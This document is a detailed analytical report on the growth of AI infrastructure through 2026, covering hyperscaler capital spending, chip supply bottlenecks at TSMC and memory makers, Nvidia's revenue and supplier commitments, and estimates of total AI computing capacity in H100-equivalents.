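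The figures match the companies' own where the two can be compared. For example, Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) gives Alphabet's 2024 capex as $52.5 billion.

Counting only AWS from Amazon, the total grew by 72% in 2024 and 71% in 2025, but the companies' spending accelerated at different times. Microsoft's rose by 45% in 2023, when AWS and Meta were still cutting theirs, and Alphabet's didn't accelerate much until 2024. A series based on Microsoft alone would therefore show the boom beginning a year earlier than one based on Alphabet.

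The wider industry grew at the same pace. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 cloud and internet companies, whose combined capex reached $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. Growth over the preceding four quarters was also 72%. The 15-month doubling time therefore doesn't seem to depend on which companies an analyst picks.

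### Quarterly totals in 2026

The four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and almost as much as in the whole of 2024. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald and Microsoft with first-quarter figures for Amazon and Alphabet from Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026). Techzine attributes Amazon's $44 billion to AWS, but the amount fits the company as a whole. Several second-quarter values are derived from growth rates.

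| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth on the year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 44 | 55 | 79 | 118% | 11 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 114% | 11 |
| Meta | 19 | 20 | 31 | 35 | 80% | 14 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 32 | 41 | 45 | 30% | 32 |
| **Total** | **114** | **132** | **172** | **210** | **84%** | **14** |

Other reports support most of these numbers. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, put the first-quarter total at more than $130 billion. PPC Land (2025) gives $19.4 billion for Meta in the third quarter of 2025, and Directions on Microsoft (2025) gives $34.9 billion for Microsoft. For Amazon's latest quarter, Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion, including finance leases, but *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, gives $77.3 billion.

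Amazon accounted for 44% of the increase over the year, and much of that was outside its cloud business, AWS. AWS spent $51.1 billion in the quarter, or 65% of the company's total. Fitzgerald puts the share at 73%, but his figures give 65%. The rest of Amazon's capex rose from about $11 billion to $28 billion. Excluding this non-AWS spending lowers growth from 84% to 76% and lengthens the doubling time from 13.6 months to 14.7.

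Microsoft's reported growth is slow partly because some of its new leases no longer count as capex and outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Quarterly figures depend a good deal on such timing. The four companies' spending rose by 22% between the second and third quarters. At that rate it would double in ten and a half months, but a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

### Epoch AI's trend and its forecast for 2026

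Companies define capital spending differently on their earnings calls, so Epoch AI builds its own series from their official filings, where US rules require standardised tags on the numbers. For Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it adds the tagged figures for cash payments for property and equipment and for new finance leases. Meta and Oracle don't use the exact lease tag, so Epoch AI estimates their lease figures from related tags. It calculates the last quarter of each fiscal year by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total, and it assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

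Epoch AI then fits a constant growth rate to the logarithm of the quarterly totals from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, through the last quarter of 2025. The fitted rate is 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Capex therefore doubled about every 15 months, with a range of 14 to 16 months based on the confidence interval. At 72% a year, capex grows by a factor of 3.9 over those two and a half years, which is why Epoch AI describes it as having quadrupled.

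The interval is narrow because the quarterly figures lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It doesn't cover errors in the lease approximations, which Epoch AI thinks may understate new finance leases. The series also leaves out operating leases, so its total understates what the companies are adding. It would understate growth too if companies are renting a rising share of their capacity. Microsoft's accounting change will by itself make that share appear to rise from mid-2026.

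In February 2026 Epoch AI extended the trend to get $770 billion for the five companies in 2026. It noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. A few months later, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported $156.1 billion for the first quarter, compared with $155.1 billion on the trend line.

The extrapolation of $770 billion now looks slightly low. Four of the companies have guided to a combined $720–740 billion, so the total will exceed the extrapolation if Oracle spends more than $30–50 billion. Oracle has guided to $92.5 billion for its fiscal year ending in May 2027. Only about half of that year falls in calendar 2026, but a total of around $800 billion still seems more likely.

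Analysts' forecasts for 2026 were worse than a simple extrapolation of the trend. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, December 2025) described forecasts of just over $600 billion for the same five companies, which implied a doubling time of 27 months. The Next Web (2026), using figures from Reuters, reports that Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. That rise of about half brought the consensus close to the figure that the extrapolation had given in February.

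### Guidance and actual spending

Companies forecast their own capital spending well once most of the year is over. In October 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year and Meta expected to spend $70–72 billion. Alphabet spent $91.5 billion and Meta spent $72.2 billion. Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025), and spent $128.3 billion on the net measure in its free cash flow statement. Using the $134.7 billion figure, which includes finance leases, would make Amazon's overshoot look more than twice as large.

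Guidance from the start of a year is less reliable, and in 2026 it was too low. In January and February, Amazon expected to spend $200 billion, Alphabet $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. By October they had raised these figures to $220 billion, $195–205 billion and $135–145 billion, an 11% increase in the combined midpoint. Fitzgerald's total for all four companies rose by more, from $640 billion to about $730 billion, but his January figure for Microsoft was his own estimate because the company hadn't yet given one for the calendar year.

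Microsoft's capital spending has come in both above and below its forecasts. In the quarter to September 2025 it spent $34.9 billion after predicting $30 billion. A year later it predicted more than $50 billion and spent $45.2 billion. It also cut its guidance for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because of late deliveries. It expects the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, so this $5 billion of spending has moved to that year.

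Amazon's guidance is the hardest to reconcile with its accounts. Its spending in the first three quarters totals about $179 billion, which leaves only $41 billion for the fourth if it is to finish the year at $220 billion. It spent almost twice that in the third quarter. The guidance covers cash spending and Fitzgerald's quarterly figures include finance leases, but those leases seem too small to explain the difference. Amazon's spending will either fall sharply in the fourth quarter or exceed its guidance. If Amazon repeats its third-quarter spending and the other three companies meet their guidance, the four will spend about $768 billion in 2026. Growth would then be 84% instead of 75%, and the doubling time just under 14 months instead of 15.

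### How much of the growth is higher prices

Some of the increase in spending is due to higher equipment prices. In April 2026 Microsoft said its planned capital spending of $190 billion for the calendar year included about $25 billion from higher component prices. Without that, the plan would be $165 billion, growth over 2025 would be 40% instead of 61%, and the doubling time would be 25 months instead of 17.

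Memory is the main cause of rising costs. Microsoft singled out memory and storage costs in October, and Techzine reports that Samsung, one of the few large memory makers, had a record profit margin of 72% on memory in the first quarter. Samsung's chief executive expected the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027.

The other companies haven't published a comparable figure in their guidance, although Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that price rises were affecting everyone in much the same way. If price rises made up the same 13% of capex at all four companies, about $96 billion of the $730 billion would be inflation. Real growth would then be 52%, a doubling time of 20 months. This estimate is rough at best, because companies with long-term supply contracts may pay less and those that buy more memory may pay more.

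When prices rise, a dollar buys less computing capacity, so spending can match its forecast in a year when the number of chips bought falls below forecast.

### The share that goes on AI

No company says exactly how much of its capex is for AI. Epoch AI points out in a study of Microsoft's assets that the filings don't give the share of growth due to AI, and that some capex only replaces old equipment. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that most of its $220 billion capex would go to AI. An estimate on the IEEE blog was about 75% for the five largest companies, or $450 billion of $600 billion, but it didn't separate AI servers from other servers in detail.

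The annual series provides a check on the IEEE blog's estimate of AI's share. AWS accounted for about 71% of Amazon's capex in the second and third quarters of 2026. If that holds for the whole year, about $64 billion of the four companies' $730 billion will go to the rest of Amazon, leaving about $666 billion. If the companies would have kept spending $128 billion a year without the AI boom, as they did in 2023, the remaining $540 billion or so is AI spending. That is 74% of the total, very close to the blog's figure.

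The same assumption puts AI spending at $250 billion in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 11 months from 2025 to 2026. This is probably somewhat too short, because companies were already buying AI chips in 2023. If $30 billion of that year's capex was for AI, the doubling time is just under 12 months. If AI has instead taken a constant share of capex, the doubling time is 15 months, the same as for total capex.

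Judging by Microsoft's accounts, the share seems to have been rising. Microsoft spent about half of its capex on chips and other short-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2025, and about three-quarters a year later. That spending nearly doubled, from roughly $17 billion to $34 billion, while total capex rose by only 30%. Price rises account for some of the increase, and not all of these chips are for AI. The change in lease accounting also reduces the rest of the total. But a forecast that *AI* spending will double each year can be close to right even if published capex takes 15 months to double.

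Alphabet's split is similar to Microsoft's. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking, and 35% on data centres. These proportions help in estimating chip purchases from capital spending, although servers contain much besides accelerators.

### Spending by other companies

Oracle and three newer data-centre builders now spend enough to change the industry total. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* collects their latest plans: $92.5 billion for Oracle in the year to May 2027, about $86 billion for Elon Musk's SpaceX in 2026, $38 billion for CoreWeave and $27 billion for Nebius. CoreWeave and Nebius are AI cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity. The four plans total about $243 billion, a third of what the four largest companies expect to spend.

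The figures for the eight companies add up to $970 billion, consistent with Epoch AI's statement that AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year. This total is less reliable than the individual figures, because SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites and Oracle's year ends five months after the others'. Some data centres could also be counted twice, first in the capex of the AI cloud company that builds them and again as a finance lease at the larger company that rents them. However, none of the eight companies is Chinese, so the total omits one of the largest markets for AI hardware.

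The newcomers also make growth harder to measure. Much of their spending barely existed in 2023, so including it would raise the industry's growth rate above that of the four largest companies. An analyst who counts their spending in the latest year but not in earlier years would exaggerate the increase.

### How long the companies can pay for it

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI found that cash capex at the same five companies had grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4's release, while operating cash flow had grown by 23% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 40 months. Epoch AI calculated that, if these trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, would reach zero. Changing the start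 date of the cash-flow trend moved that date by about a quarter in either direction.

Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion at the end of 2024 to $11.2 billion at the end of 2025 and $1.2 billion in March 2026. By June, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $7.6 billion. The outflow had reached $42.4 billion by September, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

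Epoch AI's trend implied that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but both companies had negative free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's outflow of $9.1 billion included a European fine and the cost of inventory for its chip sales, so it may not persist. Microsoft, whose free cash flow Epoch AI expected to stay positive until 2028, still had $18.6 billion that quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was still positive at $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, but capex now exceeds operating cash flow at three of them.

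Companies can keep going past this point by borrowing, selling shares or renting. FactSet (2026) found that all five of the largest were turning to outside finance. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. Heavier use of leases and joint ventures would make capex a worse guide to construction, since the spending would continue but other entities would record it.

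The companies have given only verbal guidance for 2027, all of it for higher spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would be 37% more than in 2026 and imply a doubling time of 26 months. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America's estimate goes up to $1,163 billion. If that covers the same four companies, growth would be 59% and the doubling time 18 months. Growth would be slower if the estimate also includes Oracle. If Epoch AI's 72% growth trend continued, spending by its five companies would rise from $770 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

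For capex to double in 2027, the largest four companies would have to spend about $1.46 trillion. Bank of America expects capex to exceed operating cash flow by $163 billion, which implies cash flow of about $1 trillion. Capex of $1.46 trillion would therefore leave a gap of at least $460 billion. Goldman Sachs expects the companies to take on another $400 billion of debt in 2027, so they might be able to fill a gap of that size. But they would have to raise even more the year after, unless AI revenue had by then lifted their cash flow well above its 23% trend.

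Investors may limit spending before lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and Amazon's fell by about 7%. Hood argues that Microsoft could react quickly if demand weakened, since most of its capex now goes on chips with short lead times and it can delay much of its construction. That flexibility makes the spending safer for Microsoft but harder to forecast, because a company that can cut most of its capex within a few quarters can quickly depart from a three-year trend. Alphabet may have less room to cut, because it has already committed to $924 billion of purchases.

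## Production and sales of AI chips

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew by 84% over almost the same period. Nvidia's sales grew faster than that spending partly because more than half of the increase in sales came from other buyers. How fast sales can keep growing depends mainly on three components that only a few companies make.

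### From wafer to working server

TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, by printing circuits on thin discs called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the two in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that CoWoS places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer of dense wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

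Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with other processors and network equipment, then install the boards in racks. Chip companies record revenue when control of a product passes to the buyer, usually around shipment or delivery. Nvidia can therefore record a sale to a server maker before the server is built.

The timings in the table are approximate. Epoch AI estimated those for the three components. The planning times come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

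| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| TSMC develops a new process, builds capacity and reaches high volume | 5–7 years |
| Customers start planning with TSMC | at least 2–3 years ahead |
| TSMC makes the logic dies | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Memory makers supply the HBM | at least 8 weeks before |
| TSMC packages the chip | about 8 weeks before |
| The chip company books the sale | around shipment or delivery |
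| The chip starts work in a data centre | one to several months after the sale |

The last step varies most. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia booking a sale and OpenAI being able to use the chips. This single lag covers any remaining assembly, delivery and installation. The largest cloud companies can be quicker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that they put Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

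These lags matter when comparing companies. TSMC would have made the logic dies for Nvidia's October-quarter shipments between early April and early July, so TSMC's second-quarter results match that quarter better than its third-quarter results do. Packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, or grew about 10% every eight weeks, so comparing chips shipped with packaging capacity on the same date would make packaging look about 10% less busy than it was.

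### Which step limited output

Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. It calculated these shares by adding the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to its estimates of chips sold, then using die sizes, manufacturing yields and memory per chip to estimate how much of each component those chips needed.

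Epoch AI used different evidence to estimate the supply of each component. For advanced logic, it divided TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced logic, so Epoch AI scaled the result up to a world total of 3.2–3.5 million wafers. For memory, it used Micron's market-size estimates. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so that figure depends on outside analysts.

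Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, so AI's share would be high even in a glut, and a 90% share doesn't prove that a component was scarce. Better evidence is that all three memory makers were effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. AI's low share of logic is more informative. TSMC's advanced lines were also busy, but mostly with phone, PC and networking chips, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those customers.

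The annual figures also don't show how supply constraints changed during the year. Epoch AI's quarterly data show that packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Their share then fell to roughly 80–85% as TSMC expanded production. Memory supply tightened from the first quarter of 2025, and by the second half of the year the four designers were using almost all of it.

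Part of this rise came from the loss of Chinese buyers. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before new US export controls closed off that market. That loss alone would have raised the four designers' share, but they were also buying much more memory because newer chips need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB, compared with 141 GB for the H200.

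Memory was still short in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Supplies of the other components had also tightened by 2026. In July TSMC said that packaging capacity was still insufficient, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. In October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the gap between wafer supply and demand remained large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). Nvidia has added to the pressure on wafer supply by moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process for its Rubin chips. That process provided 24% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 and 33% in the third quarter of 2026.

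A logic shortage would be harder to fix than the packaging shortage was. TSMC is converting older production lines to 3 nanometres and building new factories, but both take time. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Until then, AI companies will have to get most of their extra wafers from converted lines, higher productivity and capacity that would otherwise go to other customers.

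### Output at TSMC and the memory makers

The table compares growth along the supply chain. TSMC's figures come from its earnings calls, except the 2026 sales forecast, which is from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The other figures are Epoch AI's own or estimates it collected. Doubling times are calculated from growth in the latest year shown, using the midpoint of any range.

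| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue ($ billion) | – | 90 | 122 | 176 | 23 |
| TSMC capex ($ billion) | 30 | 30 | 41 | 60–64 | 20 |
| CoWoS capacity at year-end (thousand wafers a month) | 13–16 | 35–40 | 65–75 | – | 13 |
| HBM market ($ billion) | – | 18 | 35 | – | 13 |
| Component spending by the four designers ($ billion) | – | 22 | 52 | – | 10 |

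The parts of the supply chain that serve only AI have been doubling about once a year, while TSMC as a whole has grown much more slowly. The packaging estimate is the least certain. Combining opposite ends of its two ranges gives doubling times from 11 to 17 months, but the midpoint is close to Dean's assumption that packaging capacity would roughly double each year.

TSMC (2026) said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, which would be about $21–23 billion. In January it forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, or double about every 18 or 19 months. By July it expected faster growth but gave no new number.

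The closest published figure for 2026 is TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that also includes ordinary server processors and other chips. It accounted for 55% of the company's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. This revenue rose from about $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion in nine months, a rate that would double it in just under a year. AI accelerators probably account for most of the increase, though TSMC says AI agents have also revived demand for ordinary processors.

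TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose by 41% in US dollars, a doubling time of 24 months, and by 51% in New Taiwan dollars, a doubling time of 20 months. Nvidia and the hyperscalers report in US dollars, so TSMC's US-dollar figure is the one to compare with theirs.

TSMC's capex was flat in 2024, while the hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70%. TSMC's rose by 37% in 2025 and should rise by about 52% in 2026. To reach even the bottom of its $60–64 billion range for 2026, TSMC would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third. Only 10–20% of the budget, or about $6–13 billion, is for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

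Capex growth also overstates growth in capacity, because the plant for a given number of wafers per month costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3. 张 reports that analysts on average expect TSMC's capex to be $75 billion in 2027, which would be growth of 21%, while the bank UBS expects $90 billion, which would be growth of 45%. TSMC's spending therefore isn't on course to double each year, although AI chips can still take a growing share of its output.

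Micron's market estimates imply growth of 94% for memory in 2025, but these are dollar figures, which reflect both the amount sold and its price. Profits are even less useful as a measure of output. Samsung forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). No memory maker could expand production that fast, so most of the rise must come from higher prices.

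Memory is also the largest part of a chip's component cost. Epoch AI estimates that its share grew from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13–14% and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Of the $30 billion increase in component spending in 2025, about $20 billion went on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When each chip uses more memory, chip output can grow much more slowly than memory output. For example, if HBM production doubled and each chip needed twice as much, chip output would stay the same.

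### Nvidia's revenue and its buyers

Nvidia's data-centre revenue has doubled about once a year since the boom began. It was $47.5 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2024, already more than three times the year before. It should be about $390 billion in the year ending in January 2027. That estimate combines roughly $272 billion from the first nine months with about $121 billion for the fourth quarter, if data centres keep their 93% share of the $130 billion in total revenue that Nvidia expects for that quarter. Revenue would then have grown eightfold in three years, doubling in just under 12 months on average. The final quarter has an extra week, but excluding it would change the doubling time by only about four days.

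Growth hasn't been steady within that period. Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 66%, which implies a doubling time of 16 months. A year later growth was 110% and the doubling time 11 months. These figures include CPUs, networking equipment and complete systems as well as AI chips.

Nvidia splits the total between hyperscalers and everyone else, which it calls "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise". The table combines Tom's Hardware's figures for October 2026 with those for July from S&P Global (2026). The 2025 values are calculated from growth rates.

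| Quarter ending ($ billion) | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Total | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 41.0 | 59% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 51.2 | 69% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 89.0 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 107.6 | 56% |
| Growth, October 2025 to October 2026 | 71% | 195% | 110% | |

At those rates, sales to hyperscalers double in about 15 months and sales to other buyers in about 8 months. Other buyers accounted for 56% of the increase in Nvidia's sales over the year, so an estimate of chip sales based on hyperscaler capex would have excluded that share.

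The gap between 71% and 195% is partly due to an unusual quarter in 2025. Sales to hyperscalers jumped by 46% between July and October that year, while sales to others fell slightly. Adding the two quarters in each year gives growth of 84% for hyperscalers and 166% for others. Between July and October 2026, hyperscalers' purchases grew faster than others', by 23% compared with 18%. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, reported the split in August as about half, but other buyers' exact share was 45%.

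Hyperscaler capex and Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers also cover different things. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, which count towards capex but not Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia also sells chips to AI cloud companies, some of which rent capacity to hyperscalers. The chips behind that capacity may never appear in a hyperscaler's capex, or may appear only later as a finance lease.

Sales to other buyers may be less secure, because Nvidia supports some of them financially. It has $32 billion of agreements that guarantee AI cloud companies a minimum rental income and give Nvidia a share of anything above it. It could also owe up to $118 billion under other guarantees, including $105 billion that supports a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. If lenders became more cautious about these companies, Nvidia would have to take on more of the risk or sell fewer chips.

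### The accounting inquiry

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is examining Nvidia's accounting, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US SEC's Nvidia probe focuses on potential accounting irregularities*. Reuters couldn't establish which issues the SEC is looking at, and notes that many such investigations end without enforcement action.

On 4 December Nvidia delayed its full quarterly report and disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, which are gaps serious enough that a major error might go undetected. The weaknesses concern senior managers who didn't disclose relationships as company policy required, and staff who didn't pass internal reports on to the right people (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Nvidia is also reviewing whether certain shipments of export-controlled products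 in Taiwan complied with US rules, and how it accounted for them.

Nvidia says these weaknesses haven't caused errors in its published financial statements, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly SEC Filing, Flags Material Control Weaknesses*. But the company told investors to stop relying on its earlier assurances about its controls. The $107.6 billion figure comes from Nvidia's earnings release of 17 November, and the full report is due by 9 December.

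A correction would have to be large to change the growth rate much. If Nvidia had to remove $5.4 billion, or 5%, from its data-centre revenue for the October quarter, growth would fall from 110% to 100% and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 12. Nothing published so far points to an error of that size. If the problem turned out to be that chips went to the wrong country, estimates of national capacity would change more than the world total, since the chips would still exist.

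### Revenue, units and computing power

Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026, when units rose by about 65% and computing power doubled, show how far the two measures can diverge. Epoch AI's estimates imply that units went from roughly 485,000 to 800,000 and computing power from about 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip became about 21% more powerful:

**1.65 (units) × 1.21 (computing power per chip) ≈ 2.0 (total computing power)**

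The average TPU therefore rose from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5. Since a TPUv7 counts as 2.3, the third-quarter mix probably included a more powerful chip. This fits with CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom had started production shipments of the newer TPU 8i. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says the TPU 8i performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

The nearest revenue figures are for Broadcom's fiscal third quarter, which ended on 31 July. The investment site TIKR puts its AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion, more than three times that of a year earlier. Total company revenue rose by $7.4 billion from the previous quarter. If AI chips accounted for all of that increase, their revenue grew by about 80% that quarter, but the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The AI chip revenue also includes networking equipment and chips for other customers, such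 as Meta and OpenAI, so it doesn't show how fast TPU revenue alone grew.

None of these quarterly rates would make a sensible annual forecast, since computing power that doubled every quarter would grow 16-fold in a year. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to reach $21.7 billion in the following quarter, which would be growth of 30%.

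During an earlier TPU transition, Google received about 9% more TPUs in the fourth quarter of 2024 than in the third and paid about 11% more for them, according to estimates in Epoch AI's sales database. Their combined computing power grew by 55%, because the TPU v6e was replacing the v5e and did almost five times as many 8-bit operations per second. These percentages are uncertain, since Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of v6e chips in the fourth quarter is 118,000 to 242,000.

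Differences between chips sold at the same time are even larger. The table shows four products from the last quarter of 2024, using Epoch AI's estimates of units and prices.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Sales value | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 681,000 | 681,000 | $17.0 billion | $25,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 325,000 | 49,000 | $3.9 billion | $80,000 |
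| Google TPU v5e | 301,000 | 60,000 | $0.8 billion | $14,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 173,000 | 161,000 | $0.7 billion | $4,400 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its computing speed to meet US export rules. Measured in H100-equivalents, a dollar spent on H20s bought less than a third as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s. This understates the H20's value a little, because H100-equivalents don't account for memory, and the H20 has plenty of it. Epoch AI considers the measure most accurate for training. Google's TPUs look cheap partly because Google does much of the design itself, so its payments to Broadcom cover only part of the cost.

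A shift from Nvidia's chips to TPUs could therefore lower total chip revenue while computing power rose. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders but plans to revise its prices in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, so price rises will probably account for some of its revenue growth that year.

### What supply commitments show about future output

Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity by the end of October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule: $69 billion in the rest of fiscal 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028, $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion later. (Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2028 is mostly calendar 2027.)

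Nvidia has committed to pay suppliers $203 billion in fiscal 2028. This is a cost, so it can't be compared directly with sales. Nvidia expects total revenue to grow by 75% that year, from about $424 billion to about $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72–73%. That leaves 27–28% of revenue, or $200–207 billion, for the cost of the products it sells. The commitments fall within that range, so Nvidia seems to have secured most of the parts that its forecast requires.

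The match is less exact than it looks, because Nvidia buys parts well before it sells the finished products. Its commitments for the last quarter of fiscal 2027 are $69 billion, but its revenue and margin forecasts imply a cost of sales of only about $37 billion. Much of the difference must be for products it will sell in fiscal 2028, and some of the $203 billion will go into products for fiscal 2029.

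Growth in Nvidia's commitments to suppliers is a poor guide to growth in chip output. The total more than tripled in six months, and Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. The total rises when Nvidia signs a three-year contract instead of a one-year contract, or agrees to pay more for memory, even if next year's chip production stays the same. Commitments also don't guarantee that suppliers will finish new capacity on time, and Nvidia has said it may offer them prepayments or other help to speed up their expansion.

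Nvidia's forecast is limited by supply. In August, Nvidia (2026) expected growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, which its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, called a "supply-constrained outlook". SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) quotes her as saying that customers' own forecasts pointed to growth "doubling next year", which presumably means that revenue would double if Nvidia could make enough chips. Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% in November because demand was stronger and it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

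Growth of 75% would mean a doubling time of 15 months, compared with 12 months for total revenue in the latest quarter. Computing power could still double within a year if each dollar bought at least 14% more of it, which is less than the historical improvement of about 25% a year. Higher memory prices and Nvidia's planned price changes could remove much of that margin. The $92 billion of commitments for fiscal 2029 is a lower limit on purchases, since Nvidia added $271 billion to its total in the past six months and has more than a year to sign further contracts.

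## Growth in total AI computing capacity

By mid-2026, the AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 totalled about 33 million H100-equivalents, based on estimates from Epoch AI. That was 2.6 times the total a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of just under nine months. Capital spending at the largest technology companies doubles about every 15 months, so computing capacity seems to be growing much faster than the spending that pays for it. The reliability of this comparison depends on how Epoch AI converts revenue into chip numbers, and chip numbers into computing capacity.

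### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates most sales figures from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the part of data-centre revenue that comes from computing hardware, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It then converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents.

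Nvidia's first large shipments of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, brought in about $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of the B200, the main Blackwell chip at the time, at $33,000–42,000, with a central value of about $37,000. Dividing the revenue by the central price gives 297,000 chips. About 71% of Nvidia's quarter fell in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes even sales within each quarter, so about 212,000 of the chips are counted in the last three months of 2024.

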